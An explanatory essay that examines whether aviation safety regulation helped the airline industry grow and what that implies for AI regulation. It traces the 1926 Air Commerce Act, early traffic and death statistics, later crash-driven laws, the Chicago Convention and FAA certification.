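# Commercial aviation safety regulation as a model of safety enabling growth

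## What do advocates say aviation shows about AI?

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often point to commercial aviation, which is enormous even though governments hold it to some of the strictest safety rules in any industry. Airlines now carry 5 billion passengers a year, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a November 2026 newsletter essay on international AI governance. In its simplest form, the advocates' argument is that flying was dangerous, rules made it safe, people came to trust it, and the industry grew.

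Flying has become much safer. Aleksandar Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026), an essay that presents aviation as a model for self-driving taxis, reports 100 fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown at the end of the 1920s. At today's traffic, that rate would mean 20 fatal airliner crashes every day. It fell to 10 in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper which argues that regulation and innovation do not conflict, reports that a passenger's risk per departure fell from 1 in 25,000 in the United States or Canada in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in the United States or European Union in recent years. Neither set of figures separates the effect of rules from that of better engines and instruments, and neither shows why people bought tickets.

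Four institutions come up throughout this debate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States and runs air traffic control. It certifies aircraft, factories, airlines and pilots, which means it officially approves them as meeting safety rules before they go into service. Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after a collision over the Grand Canyon killed all 128 people aboard two planes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, including more than 153,000 in aviation since 1967. It is independent of the FAA and cannot make rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets common standards for national regulators to apply. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, takes confidential reports of errors and near misses from pilots,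 controllers and other aviation workers.

"Regulation" here means safety regulation, the rules on how companies design, build, fly and maintain aircraft. For decades governments also imposed economic regulation, controlling routes, fares and entry to the market, which the United States largely ended for airlines in 1978. Governments handled the two separately as early as 1944, when more than 50 nations met in Chicago to plan postwar aviation. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, but the United States did not. Regroup Playbook recounts that the delegates never settled this dispute and left market access to deals between pairs of countries. Meanwhile, their subcommittees agreed on weather reporting, air traffic control and pilot licensing. Advocates of an aviation model for AI have these shared technical standards in mind.

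### Three claims in one argument

A safety rule could make an industry bigger in at least three ways. Advocates often don't distinguish them, but they concern different people, and any one could occur without the others.

The most familiar claim is that safety rules created demand by making people trust air travel enough to fly. Bauranov writes that aircraft makers backed the first federal aviation law, in 1926, for this reason. The claim is true only if fear kept many would-be passengers from flying, if rules reduced the danger beyond what better machines and the airlines' own caution achieved, and if passengers responded to the lower danger rather than to cheaper tickets or faster planes. Advocates also have to explain why a government should step in, since airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. One explanation is that passengers cannot inspect an airplane, and a crash on one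 airline frightens the customers of all the others, so each company depends on the care its rivals take. Applied to AI, the claim requires that distrust is keeping people or businesses from using AI, and that official approval would change their minds.

The certainty claim is that clear common rules let manufacturers and airlines invest and sell across borders. A company that spends years developing a new aircraft wants to know what the regulator will require at the end, and it wants other countries to accept the result. The claim holds if uncertainty about the rules was holding back investment, if the rules then stayed stable enough to plan around, and if the gain exceeded the cost of complying. It doesn't depend on the rules having made anybody safer, because a standard with no effect on accidents could still open a market if every country recognized it.

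The learning claim is that investigating and reporting failures made the product better, and so easier to sell. The two parts need separate evidence. Shared reports may well prevent accidents, but the idea that fewer accidents sell more tickets depends, like the trust claim, on passengers being nervous about flying, unless the improvement also pays off in some other way, such as lower repair costs. For AI, the learning claim requires failures that recur across companies, so that one developer's report is useful to another, and someone who can work out why a system failed.

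### Advocates on trust and investment

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, has made the boldest claim about trust. The Straits Times, in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026), reported a September post in which Teo described the thousands of standards behind an ordinary flight, from building the aircraft to managing the airport. Teo argued that without such assurances, neither passengers nor crew would board, and civil aviation would never have grown. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the rules helped. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, was more cautious in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* (2026). Shahidi said a strong safety framework can enable innovation, because society adopts a new technology more readily when it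 is confident that someone is managing the risks.

*AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation* (Murdick and Vogel, 2025), a commentary in the magazine *Fortune*, also starts from passengers' confidence. Dewey Murdick directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University, and Miriam Vogel ran EqualAI, a non-profit that helps organizations govern their use of AI. They write that nearly three million Americans fly every day, and that most of them board and send their families without being able to explain how an airplane works or how investigators study a crash. Murdick and Vogel say this confidence "arguably" comes from a long record of safety improvements, which the industry made partly voluntarily and partly under pressure from lawsuits and regulators.

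These advocates credit regulation as only one of several causes, and much of their case appeals to self-interest. They say airlines discovered that safety is a "business imperative", and that an AI company that skimps on it risks losing market value, facing expensive litigation and losing consumer trust that can take years to repair. By their timeline, commercial flights took two decades to scale up, while today's foundation of safety measures and technical standards took half a century to build. Growth therefore began well before the safety system was complete, which complicates the four-step story.

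Other advocates put more weight on the industry's own motives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, credits aviation's record partly to the alignment of the industry's interests with public safety. If that is right, the industry became safer partly because it needed passengers. The paper also notes that trust in both Boeing and the FAA declined after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Duranton and Lyon (2025), writing about the security of chatbots and similar systems, say that aviation won public trust by adopting rigorous safety protocols, which a company can do without a regulator. They are concerned with reluctant business customers, and cite a study by the consultancy BCG in which three-quarters of executives called cybersecurity a major obstacle to expanding their use of AI.

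Gautam Mukunda, who writes on leadership and innovation, combines the trust and certainty claims. The full title of his July 2025 column, *How to Regulate AI?*, gives airlines as the model. In his newsletter essay *Regulating AI Won’t Slow Innovation. It Might Save It*, Mukunda takes the creation of the FAA in 1958 as the precedent for a federal AI agency. The agency could certify the riskiest models, stress-test new ones, investigate accidents and publish its safety audits, so that developers and users would have certainty. He argues that if the government did this well, public trust would rise, and investment and adoption would rise with it.

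Mukunda's proposal differs from the aviation system in two ways. His agency would both certify products and investigate their failures, whereas in US aviation the FAA certifies and the NTSB investigates. He also wants states to add their own rules to a federal minimum, because he thinks nobody yet knows what good AI regulation looks like and fifty experiments will teach more than one. That may be sensible, but it is in tension with the claim that regulation gives companies certainty, since they would have to plan around many sets of rules instead of one.

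The most concrete case for the certainty claim is also the oldest. Will Hunt, a research analyst at the same Georgetown center, wrote in Fortune in November 2020 about Andy Taylor, an air traffic controller at London's Heathrow airport. Taylor was leading an effort at NATS, the British air traffic control provider, to automate one small task. Whenever a plane clears the runway, a controller has to notice, flag it and tell the next plane that the runway is free. A camera system with AI could do this, and short delays add up at an airport with flights booked end to end from 6 a.m. to 11:30 p.m.

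According to Hunt, Taylor's biggest obstacle was the lack of safety rules for AI in aviation. Regulators certify aviation systems by analyzing every possible input and output, an approach that often fails for AI models because tiny changes in input can change how they respond. With no suitable standard to meet, NATS had to build its safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use) from scratch. Taylor complained that there was no requirement to point to and say "I'm using that particular requirement." Manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus knew that rules for AI would come eventually, and most were reluctant to invest heavily in a product that those rules might exclude. Hunt concluded that executives who favor innovation should worry less about new regulation and help to write it.

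Air traffic control is already subject to extensive safety rules, which Hunt calls deeply incompatible with AI, and everyone in the industry expects more of them. Where no one expects regulation, missing rules don't hold anyone back, and Hunt grants that a hands-off approach might foster innovation on the internet. His reasoning therefore applies to AI models in general only if their developers hold back because they expect binding rules.

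Advocates apply the same reasoning to international standards. Regroup Playbook credits ICAO's standards with giving the industry the confidence to make long-term investments in new aircraft and technology, and proposes exploring an "ICAO for AI". It cites a warning from the International Chamber of Commerce that a patchwork of national AI standards is already raising the cost of doing business. This argument is almost entirely about certainty for businesses, with little about the traveling public.

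### Advocates on learning from failure

Joe Garvin made an early version of the aviation comparison in *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?*, published by the World Economic Forum in August 2022. Garvin began with a 1978 flight from Denver that ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb of Portland, killing 10 people, because the crew had not got their warning across to the pilot. Airlines responded with crew resource management, training in communication and group decisions that flight crews everywhere now have to take. Garvin proposed equivalent training for AI teams, licenses for the people who build and operate AI systems, and confidential databases where AI workers and users could report problems. Garvin wanted the AI industry to "flourish safely", but did not argue that these practices had made aviation flourish.

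Murdick and Vogel argue that reporting safety failures would also help AI companies commercially. They propose a "black box" for AI, named after an aircraft's flight data recorder, that would capture what happened when a system failed so that others could prevent a repeat. They would require AI companies by law to report high-risk incidents, and would set up a confidential, non-punitive channel for voluntary reports. Companies that track their own and others' failures build better products and avoid costly mistakes, they write, which makes reporting a "rare case" in which a compliance requirement benefits companies immediately. They also suggest tax incentives and legal protection to encourage companies to take part, and warn governments not to overburden them with paperwork. If the benefits to companies were as clear as they say, companies would need less encouragement. The most likely explanation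 is that much of the benefit of a report goes to the reporter's competitors.

Bauranov uses self-driving cars to show what happens in an AI industry without a system for learning from failures. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, failed to detect her underneath, and dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report, and General Motors eventually closed the business. Eight months later, a Waymo car snagged a metal barrier and scraped five parked vehicles while trying to pull over. Bauranov contrasts these accidents with the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 in the Atlantic. Investigators found that ice had disrupted the speed sensors and that the pilots had then held the plane in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on all its planes of two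 types, other manufacturers tested theirs, and airlines around the world had to train pilots for high-altitude stalls. Bauranov thinks a new technology can survive isolated failures if the public believes that the system learns from them.

James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, makes an argument only about safety. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, he describes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which companies, unions and US government agencies formed in 1997. Its members agreed not to compete on safety and to share their data openly, and Higgins asks when anyone last saw an airline advertise that it was safer than another. The team looks for trends in anonymous reports and routine flight data so that it can spot problems such as increasingly risky runway approaches before one ends in a crash. Higgins would like a similar body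 for AI, and a button in every AI product that reports an unsafe answer to both that body and the company. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, drew on the same practice in October 2026, when he proposed that interested countries start with a small scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents and near misses, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Neither proposal depends on the claim that such reports made air travel grow.

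### The FAA as a model for testing

Chloe Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*, reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the audience at a London technology festival in September 2023 whether they would like to board a plane that no one had ever tested. He added that even sandwiches face much more regulation than AI. The question appeals to trust, but Russell wanted prohibitions. He said governments should forbid certain behaviors outright, such as an AI system copying itself or breaking into a computer, take offending systems off the market at once, and fine the developer 10% of its annual revenue. He argued that technology companies had repeated the objection that regulation stifles innovation until governments stopped acting, but he did not claim that regulation makes industries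 grow. Other speakers pressed the objection, including Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, who saw a link between Europe's stricter rules and its lack of technology companies of global scale.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similarly limited comparison in June 2026, likening AI to aviation in its hazards and in the need for checks before release. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would go through technical testing and auditing as airplanes do, and the government could block or reverse the release of one that presented unacceptable risks in any of four specified areas. Amodei chose airplanes, along with cars and drugs, because they are essential to the modern economy and can kill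 large numbers of people when badly designed or operated.

On growth, Amodei starts from the opposite assumption to Mukunda's. He introduces his FAA proposal by describing a dilemma between innovation and safety that every new technology presents. He writes that regulation has improved lives around the world but can also reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For these reasons, Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei now favors binding rules because he thinks the dangers have become definite enough to justify them despite their drawbacks. He does not argue that the rules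 will bring enough growth to offset those drawbacks, or that safety rules made aviation grow.

*Business Standard*, an Indian newspaper, summarized Dario Amodei's essay under the headline *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma* (2026). A *Los Angeles Times* column, *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), presented the FAA comparison as a call for binding regulation and expressed doubt that the industry wanted any rules except those it had designed. Both descriptions are fair, but someone who knew the essay only through them might well mistake it for another argument, like Mukunda's, that safety rules help an industry grow.

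The two positions depend on different evidence. If historians showed that cheap fares alone had filled the airplanes, Teo's argument would fail and Mukunda's would be much weaker, but Amodei's would be unaffected. Amodei's proposal would be hard to defend if no test before release could predict how an AI model behaves afterward, but Murdick and Vogel's incident reports would be just as useful.

Amodei has called for an FAA for frontier models, but for drugs that AI may help to discover, he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing a danger. A drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval process, partly because the agencies assume that most candidates will fail. He expects AI to overload that system unless it is reformed.

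## Did the aviation industry ask to be regulated, and did growth follow?

Much of the American aviation industry did ask for federal safety rules, and nearly all the growth in American air travel came after Congress passed them in 1926. That timing fits Teo and Mukunda's argument. But in the same few years the government also began paying private airlines to carry mail and lit their routes at public expense, Charles Lindbergh flew to Paris, and airplanes got much better. The timing alone doesn't establish which of these caused the growth.

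### American flying before 1926

World War I left the United States with a large surplus of military airplanes and few civilian uses for them. *Taking Off* (Johnson, 2011), a dissertation on federal aviation policy between the wars, describes the typical American flyer of those years as a lone barnstormer who went from town to town selling rides, often to people who had never seen an airplane. Manufacturers had to compete with surplus airplanes and sold few new ones. They built 98 civil aircraft in 1919 and 60 in 1924, according to *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1958* (Aircraft Industries Association, 1958), their trade body's yearbook.

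Anyone could fly, and the federal government had no power to license a pilot or ground an unsafe airplane. Downs writes in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* that the first airlines also lacked adequate aircraft, airports, marked routes, liability insurance and public confidence. Without insurance, an operator that crashed with passengers aboard had to pay any claims itself, which gave cautious investors a good reason to stay away.

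The only dependable service was the mail. Army pilots began flying it between Washington and New York in May 1918, and the Post Office took over that August, later extending the route to California. By 1924 a letter could cross the country in 35 hours, three days faster than by the fastest train, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. The service lost money throughout. EBSCO's reference article *Air Commerce Act Creates a Federal Airways System* puts its total cost from 1918 to 1927 at $17.5 million, against a little over $5 million in postage. So the government supported commercial flying for years before it began regulating it.

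### Who wanted the law, and who didn't

The FAA (2012) writes that President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act after leading aviation companies pressed for it, because they thought commercial flying would fall short of what it could become unless Washington stepped in. *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the FAA's profile of the first federal aviation regulator, adds that companies feared disaster as untested planes and unqualified pilots filled the skies. The FAA has an interest in describing its own founding this way.

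Downs, an archivist, broadly agrees but finds the industry less united. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, liked to call aviation the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. Downs considers this not quite accurate. Manufacturers distrusted each other and fought over a tiny market, and aviation's advocates often couldn't agree on what to ask for. Several bills had failed by 1925. The most effective advocate was William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had trained pilots during the war and wrote much of the House version of the bill.

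Besides inspection, companies wanted the government to keep running the beacons and emergency landing fields that the Post Office had built. Under the Contract Air Mail Act of 1925, the Post Office was handing its routes to private carriers, partly because railroads had complained that a tax-funded air service was taking their mail revenue. The new carriers were too small and too poor to maintain the beacons and fields themselves. When airlines asked for federal regulation, they were also asking for expensive public works, and it is unclear how many would have lobbied for the safety rules alone.

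Several groups resisted the bill. Defenders of the states' powers feared that the federal government would take over a field the states had been slow to enter. Many politicians suspected an "aviation trust", because investigators were still examining the industry's dismal wartime production. Some members of Congress thought the bill would give the secretary of commerce too much power, commit the government to paying for airports, or take away landowners' rights to the air above their property. Supporters of General Billy Mitchell, an outspoken advocate of air power, wanted a different law that would put civil and military flying under a single department.

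Coolidge usually preferred not to intervene, but he saw Mitchell's campaign as a threat. In September 1925 he gave the question to a board under Dwight Morrow, a banker and college friend. The board heard 99 witnesses and reported in little more than a month, ahead of a House committee that Coolidge expected to be hostile. It recommended keeping civil and military aviation apart and creating a civil aviation bureau in the Commerce Department.

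The Senate passed a bill that December, and the House passed a stronger one in April 1926. The House bill covered flights within a single state. Defenders of states' powers had been expected to fight this but put up little resistance. To reconcile the bills, negotiators consulted the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the government's aviation research body. Its experts compared airports to docks, which local governments built, and lighted airways to the navigation aids that Washington provided for ships. They advised against licensing flights within a state. Downs points out that the experts ignored the danger of mixing regulated planes with unregulated ones. The negotiators took most of the advice but made everyone on the federal airways obey the same traffic rules. The states kept a theoretical power over local flying but never used it.

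### What the Act required

Coolidge signed U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1926) on May 20, 1926. The secretary of commerce's first duty under the Act was to "foster air commerce" by encouraging airports and airways, supporting research and advising on weather services, and the power to regulate came second.

Anyone flying between states for business needed a registered aircraft with a certificate of airworthiness, and pilots and mechanics needed certificates too. For a new aircraft, the secretary could demand the design, the calculations behind it, and details of the materials and construction methods. He could order inspections of planes already in service and change their ratings. He could also accept reports from the manufacturer's own qualified employees, an early version of the practice now called delegation. An owner or pilot who lost a certificate could demand a public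 hearing within 20 days. Flying without a certificate carried a $500 penalty, which the secretary could reduce.

The Act required the secretary to designate airways and, as far as Congress provided the money, to equip them with lights and radio, but it barred him from building airports. It also required him to investigate accidents and publish their causes.

MacCracken became the first head of the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch and issued its first regulations on December 31, 1926. They gave owners, pilots and mechanics until May 1927 to apply for licenses, and let applicants keep operating until July while they waited. In March 1927 the Branch approved its first aircraft design, a three-seat open biplane called the Buhl Airster. MacCracken offered the first pilot's license to Orville Wright, who said he didn't need a license to prove he had been first to fly, so MacCracken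 took it himself.

### Passengers and deaths, 1926 to 1958

The Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1945* (1945) has the most complete early figures, which come from the Civil Aeronautics Administration, a successor to MacCracken's office. They cover domestic airlines and include people who flew free.

| Year | Passengers | Deaths per million miles flown | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
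| 1926 | 5,782 | no figure | Air Commerce Act; private carriers begin flying mail |
| 1927 | 8,661 | 0.87 | First federal licenses; Lindbergh's flight |
| 1928 | 47,840 | 2.21 | First full year of licensing |
| 1929 | 159,751 | 1.61 | Beacons now light the whole transcontinental airway |
| 1931 | 469,981 | 0.89 | Knute Rockne dies in a crash |
| 1932 | 474,279 | 0.79 | |
| 1933 | 493,141 | 0.57 | |
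| 1934 | 461,743 | 0.71 | Government cancels the mail contracts, then awards new ones |
| 1935 | 746,946 | 0.52 | Senator Bronson Cutting dies in a crash |
| 1936 | 1,020,931 | 0.96 | Airlines begin flying the DC-3 |
| 1938 | 1,343,427 | 0.50 | Civil Aeronautics Act |
| 1939 | 1,876,051 | 0.15 | |
| 1940 | 2,959,480 | 0.41 | |
| 1941 | 4,060,545 | 0.33 | |
| 1944 | 4,668,330 | 0.41 | Chicago conference |

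Single years deserve caution, because the numbers of crashes were small. The 1927 rate reflects four fatal accidents and the 1939 rate only two.

Passenger traffic was much higher after the war. According to Barger's *The Transportation Industries, 1889-1946* (1951), paying passengers flew 2.2 billion miles on domestic airlines in 1944 and 5.9 billion in 1946. Deaths relative to traffic fell over the longer run. Time's *Safety Upstairs* (1940) reported one passenger death for every 10 million passenger-miles in 1936 and one for every 82 million in 1939, or about 10 and 1.2 deaths per 100 million. According to Time (1960), the rate on scheduled American flights was 0.38 in 1958 but nearly doubled to 0.73 in 1959, the highest since 1952.

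### What the sequence can show

Domestic airlines carried about 700 times as many passengers in 1941 as in 1926, all under a federal licensing system. This is good evidence that safety rules don't necessarily stifle a young industry. But the early rules were light. They relied on manufacturers' own paperwork and let people keep flying while their applications were pending, so the growth is weaker evidence about the effects of heavier rules.

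It is much harder to say that the rules caused the growth, because the money came first. Downs credits the 1925 mail act, not the safety law, with drawing big business into aviation. Manufacturers' output had already risen from 60 civil aircraft in 1924 to 654 in 1926, and the Aeronautics Branch did not make its first airworthiness inspection until December 1926. Some investors may have been counting on the law before it passed, which would support the claim that regulation gave them certainty, but the mail contracts were a firmer basis for investment.

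Airlines depended on those contracts. Mail brought in 82.5% of their revenue in 1931 and still a third in 1939. The Post Office spent about $17 million on airmail in fiscal 1931 while collecting $6.2 million in postage. The year 1934 offers a rough test of this dependence. In February, President Franklin Roosevelt canceled the contracts after Senate investigators accused his predecessor's postmaster general of steering them to large companies. Army pilots flew the mail for a few months, with many accidents, before airlines got new contracts. In 1934 as a whole, airlines flew 16% fewer miles a day than in 1933 and carried 6% fewer passengers, although the safety rules hadn't changed. Passengers flew farther on average, so total passenger-miles still rose.

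Lindbergh's flight in May 1927 came weeks after the first licenses, so their effects can't be separated in annual figures. His fame is the more likely reason that Americans rushed to learn to fly. The government issued 545 student pilot certificates in 1927 and 9,717 in 1928, though the first figure is probably too low for a fair comparison because licensing was so new. The effect of licensing is also hard to separate from that of the Commerce Department's lights. Lighted airways grew from about 2,000 miles in 1926 to more than 12,000 in 1929. The lights and the licenses came from the same Act, so even if the Act did cause growth, much of that growth could have come from its public works.

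The DC-3, a twin-engine Douglas airliner, arrived in the mid-1930s. Carrying a ton of payload one mile cost 27 cents on a DC-3, compared with 37 cents on a leading airliner of 1933. By the end of 1941, 267 of the airlines' 341 aircraft were DC-3s. The best airplane of the period thus arrived just as passenger numbers began to grow rapidly for a second time. How much such planes and the lower fares they allowed contributed to that growth is outside the scope of this section.

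If the trust claim is right that fear was keeping people on the ground, growth should have tracked safety and not just followed regulation. More people should have flown as flying became less deadly, and fewer after bad years. The figures fit this only loosely. In 1928 the death rate more than doubled, yet airlines carried over five times as many passengers as the year before. Passenger numbers more than tripled in 1929. In 1936 the death rate nearly doubled and traffic rose 37%. The best evidence for the trust claim is from 1939, when airlines set a safety record. They carried 58% more people the following year, but fares had also fallen and the economy was recovering. Most people who flew in the late 1920s were probably the least fearful, and passenger figures don't show how many others stayed away.

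Insurance coverage is another measure of trust in flying, because insurers had money at stake. By 1945, life insurance companies generally covered their customers on scheduled airlines without restrictions, but many still excluded private flying. Private pilots also needed federal certificates, but their accident record was worse. In 1941 private flying killed 0.9 people per million miles, almost three times the airline rate. Insuring a $2,000 private plane cost $458. Insurers seem to have responded to the number of crashes, so federal approval helped only as far as it had reduced them.

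### Laws that followed crashes

Lawmakers usually acted after widely publicized crashes, and seldom because of accident rates. Pilots call this the tombstone mentality, a phrase that appears in AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958*. The article describes politicians promising a nervous public that regulation would fix the problem, and adds that it often did, or at least helped. It is right about the pattern, but goes too far in saying that the Commerce Department did nothing before 1940. The department had been licensing pilots and planes since 1927.

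On March 31, 1931, a TWA Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas, killing all eight people aboard, including Knute Rockne, Notre Dame's football coach and one of the most famous men in America. Investigators came to suspect the wooden wing, which inspectors had to take apart to examine its interior. The Aeronautics Branch barred planes of that type from carrying passengers until their owners had them checked. The 1926 Act required the secretary to make the causes of accidents public, but the Branch had kept its findings on individual crashes to itself. After Rockne's death, the press and public would no longer accept that. The following year, TWA asked manufacturers for a new airliner, preferably all metal, and the design that Douglas offered grew into the DC-3. So part of the improvement in aircraft, which seems to be a rival explanation for growth, was partly a response to a crash.

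Passenger numbers rose by less than 1% in 1932, the worst year of the Depression. The Depression may explain this better than fear after Rockne's death, since passengers flew 19% more miles than in 1931.

In May 1935, a TWA plane ran low on fuel in bad weather and crashed in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Commerce Department put much of the blame on the airline. A Senate committee held its own hearings and blamed the department, partly for the condition of its radio beacons. The dispute showed that the department was investigating accidents that its own mistakes might have caused, and Congress later gave that job to a separate body.

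Cutting's death gave his colleagues a personal reason to act, but Johnson also traces the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 to a commission that Roosevelt had sought after the mail scandal. The Act moved regulation of civil aviation from the Commerce Department to a new, independent Civil Aeronautics Authority, which set safety standards and also controlled fares and routes. Two years later Roosevelt divided its work between a board that wrote the safety rules and an administration that enforced them.

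Airlines sometimes acted before the government did. As growing traffic raised the risk of collisions, the department encouraged a group of airlines in 1935 to set up the first three traffic control centers. The department took over the centers the following year, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and had 24 by 1944. This is consistent with an industry that wanted common rules and was glad to let the government pay for them.

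The system still left large parts of the sky uncontrolled. On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 that had left Los Angeles within minutes of each other collided over the Grand Canyon. Both were flying outside the controlled airways, where controllers did not keep planes apart and pilots had to see and avoid each other. Afterward Congress paid for more radar and controllers, but military and civilian authorities still managed their flights separately. In the spring of 1958, an Air Force fighter hit a DC-7 near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and within weeks a military jet trainer struck another airliner over Maryland.

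Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act that August. It created an independent Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to write safety rules and manage the airspace for both civil and military aircraft. The passenger death rate on scheduled airlines that year was roughly a twenty-fifth of the 1936 rate, so Congress wrote its strongest aviation law when flying was already far safer for the individual passenger. But more people were flying, in faster planes and more crowded skies, and a voluntary system that relied on pilots watching for other planes could no longer keep them apart. Growth was at least as much a cause of the new rules as a result of regulation.

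An AVweb writer remembers airport kiosks selling life insurance to departing passengers as late as 1960. Travelers who bought a policy were evidently still afraid, but they flew anyway.

### The Chicago Convention

The rules for flights between countries grew out of the Second World War rather than any single crash. Delegates met in Chicago in November 1944 because the war had produced long-range aircraft, radar and new airfields around the world, while international flying still depended on a patchwork of prewar agreements. They also quarreled over routes and fares, because the United States had most of the transport planes and Britain feared that American airlines would take over the world's routes.

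The delegates agreed more easily on technical matters. Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and an American delegate, joked to reporters that everybody was against bad weather. On December 7 the delegates signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which left each country to decide which foreign airlines could run scheduled services to it. The Convention also created ICAO, which formally began work in April 1947 and became a UN agency later that year.

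A government that can't or won't meet an ICAO standard has to notify the organization of the difference. If a country meets the minimum standards, other members must recognize the airworthiness certificates and pilot licenses it issues. The strongest argument that regulation gave airlines certainty is that, without this recognition, an airline might have needed a separate approval for each plane in every country it served.

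International traffic was growing even before ICAO formally began. By Barger's count, American airlines flew 311 million international passenger-miles in 1944 and 1.1 billion in 1946. Growth continued under the organization's rules. ICAO's figures for world aviation, printed in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, imply that passenger-miles roughly doubled between 1952 and 1958, from about 25 billion to 53 billion, while the death rate fell by nearly a quarter. Common standards made it practical for an airline to fly the same plane into dozens of countries, but selling tickets there still depended on agreements that governments had failed to reach in Chicago.

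## How is an airliner certified, and what happens when certification fails?

When one country recognizes another's airworthiness certificates under the Chicago Convention, it relies on checks made by the other country's regulator. In the United States, the FAA must approve an airliner's design, the factory that builds it, each finished aircraft and the airline that flies it before it can carry paying passengers. For each approval, the applicant has to prove that it meets the rules, and the FAA decides whether the proof is good enough.

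### Four approvals

The type certificate, which approves the design, usually takes longest. According to eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, a manufacturer must meet the rules in force on the day it applies, along with any special conditions the FAA adds. For each rule, the manufacturer drafts a plan listing the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show compliance. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) explains that the agency then judges whether these methods are sound and sets the results that will count as a pass.

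The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement and certify that it does. The FAA can refuse a certificate without finding a fault. But an applicant who provides the proof, and whose design the FAA finds compliant, is "entitled" to a certificate, according to the regulation as reprinted for training by ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair companies. This supports the certainty claim, because approval depends much more on published rules than on an official's goodwill.

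Before the official flight tests, the manufacturer has to show that the structure meets requirements, finish ground tests, and submit a report of its own test flights signed by its test pilot. It must then make every further flight test the FAA finds necessary, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). The 737-10 is a longer version of a plane already in service, yet its testing included 976 flights, more than 2,060 hours in the air and about 1,040 hours of ground tests, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026).

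A factory can build a good design badly, so the manufacturer also needs a production certificate. It has to describe its facilities, suppliers and inspections, and the FAA audits its quality system. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder may then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds "without further showing". The manufacturer doesn't have to prove the design again each time because the FAA has accepted that the factory can copy it reliably.

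An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft. At the end of production, an inspector examines the plane and its records and confirms that it is safe to operate. The inspector may work for the manufacturer, because the FAA can let a company's own staff make these findings on the agency's behalf. This practice, called delegation, also extends to parts of the design approval.

The FAA's *Introduction to Certification* describes five phases, with three gates between them, that the airline must complete to earn an operating certificate. The airline must plan and carry out demonstrations of an emergency evacuation, a landing on water and its ordinary operations. The FAA's *Completing the Certification Process* also requires a check that the airline's aircraft still match their approved design. A certified airline can buy a new type of plane without repeating the company's certification,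 but the FAA continues to review its programs.

### How unlikely must a failure be?

Much of the proof for a type certificate concerns what happens when something breaks. Engineers list the failure conditions, meaning the dangerous states that one or more faults could put the plane in, such as the loss of all its flight displays. They rate the severity of each one, and the worse the effect, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to one accepted way of meeting the rule, sets out this scale:

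| Severity | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to fly reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
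| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators who were writing standards for the supersonic airliner took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those accidents, so they wanted systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Proving that for every hazard added together was impractical. The regulators assumed instead that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

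1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. The training company Sassofia (2024) reports that European guidance starts from the same accident rate and the same 10%. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the same billion-hour figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas.

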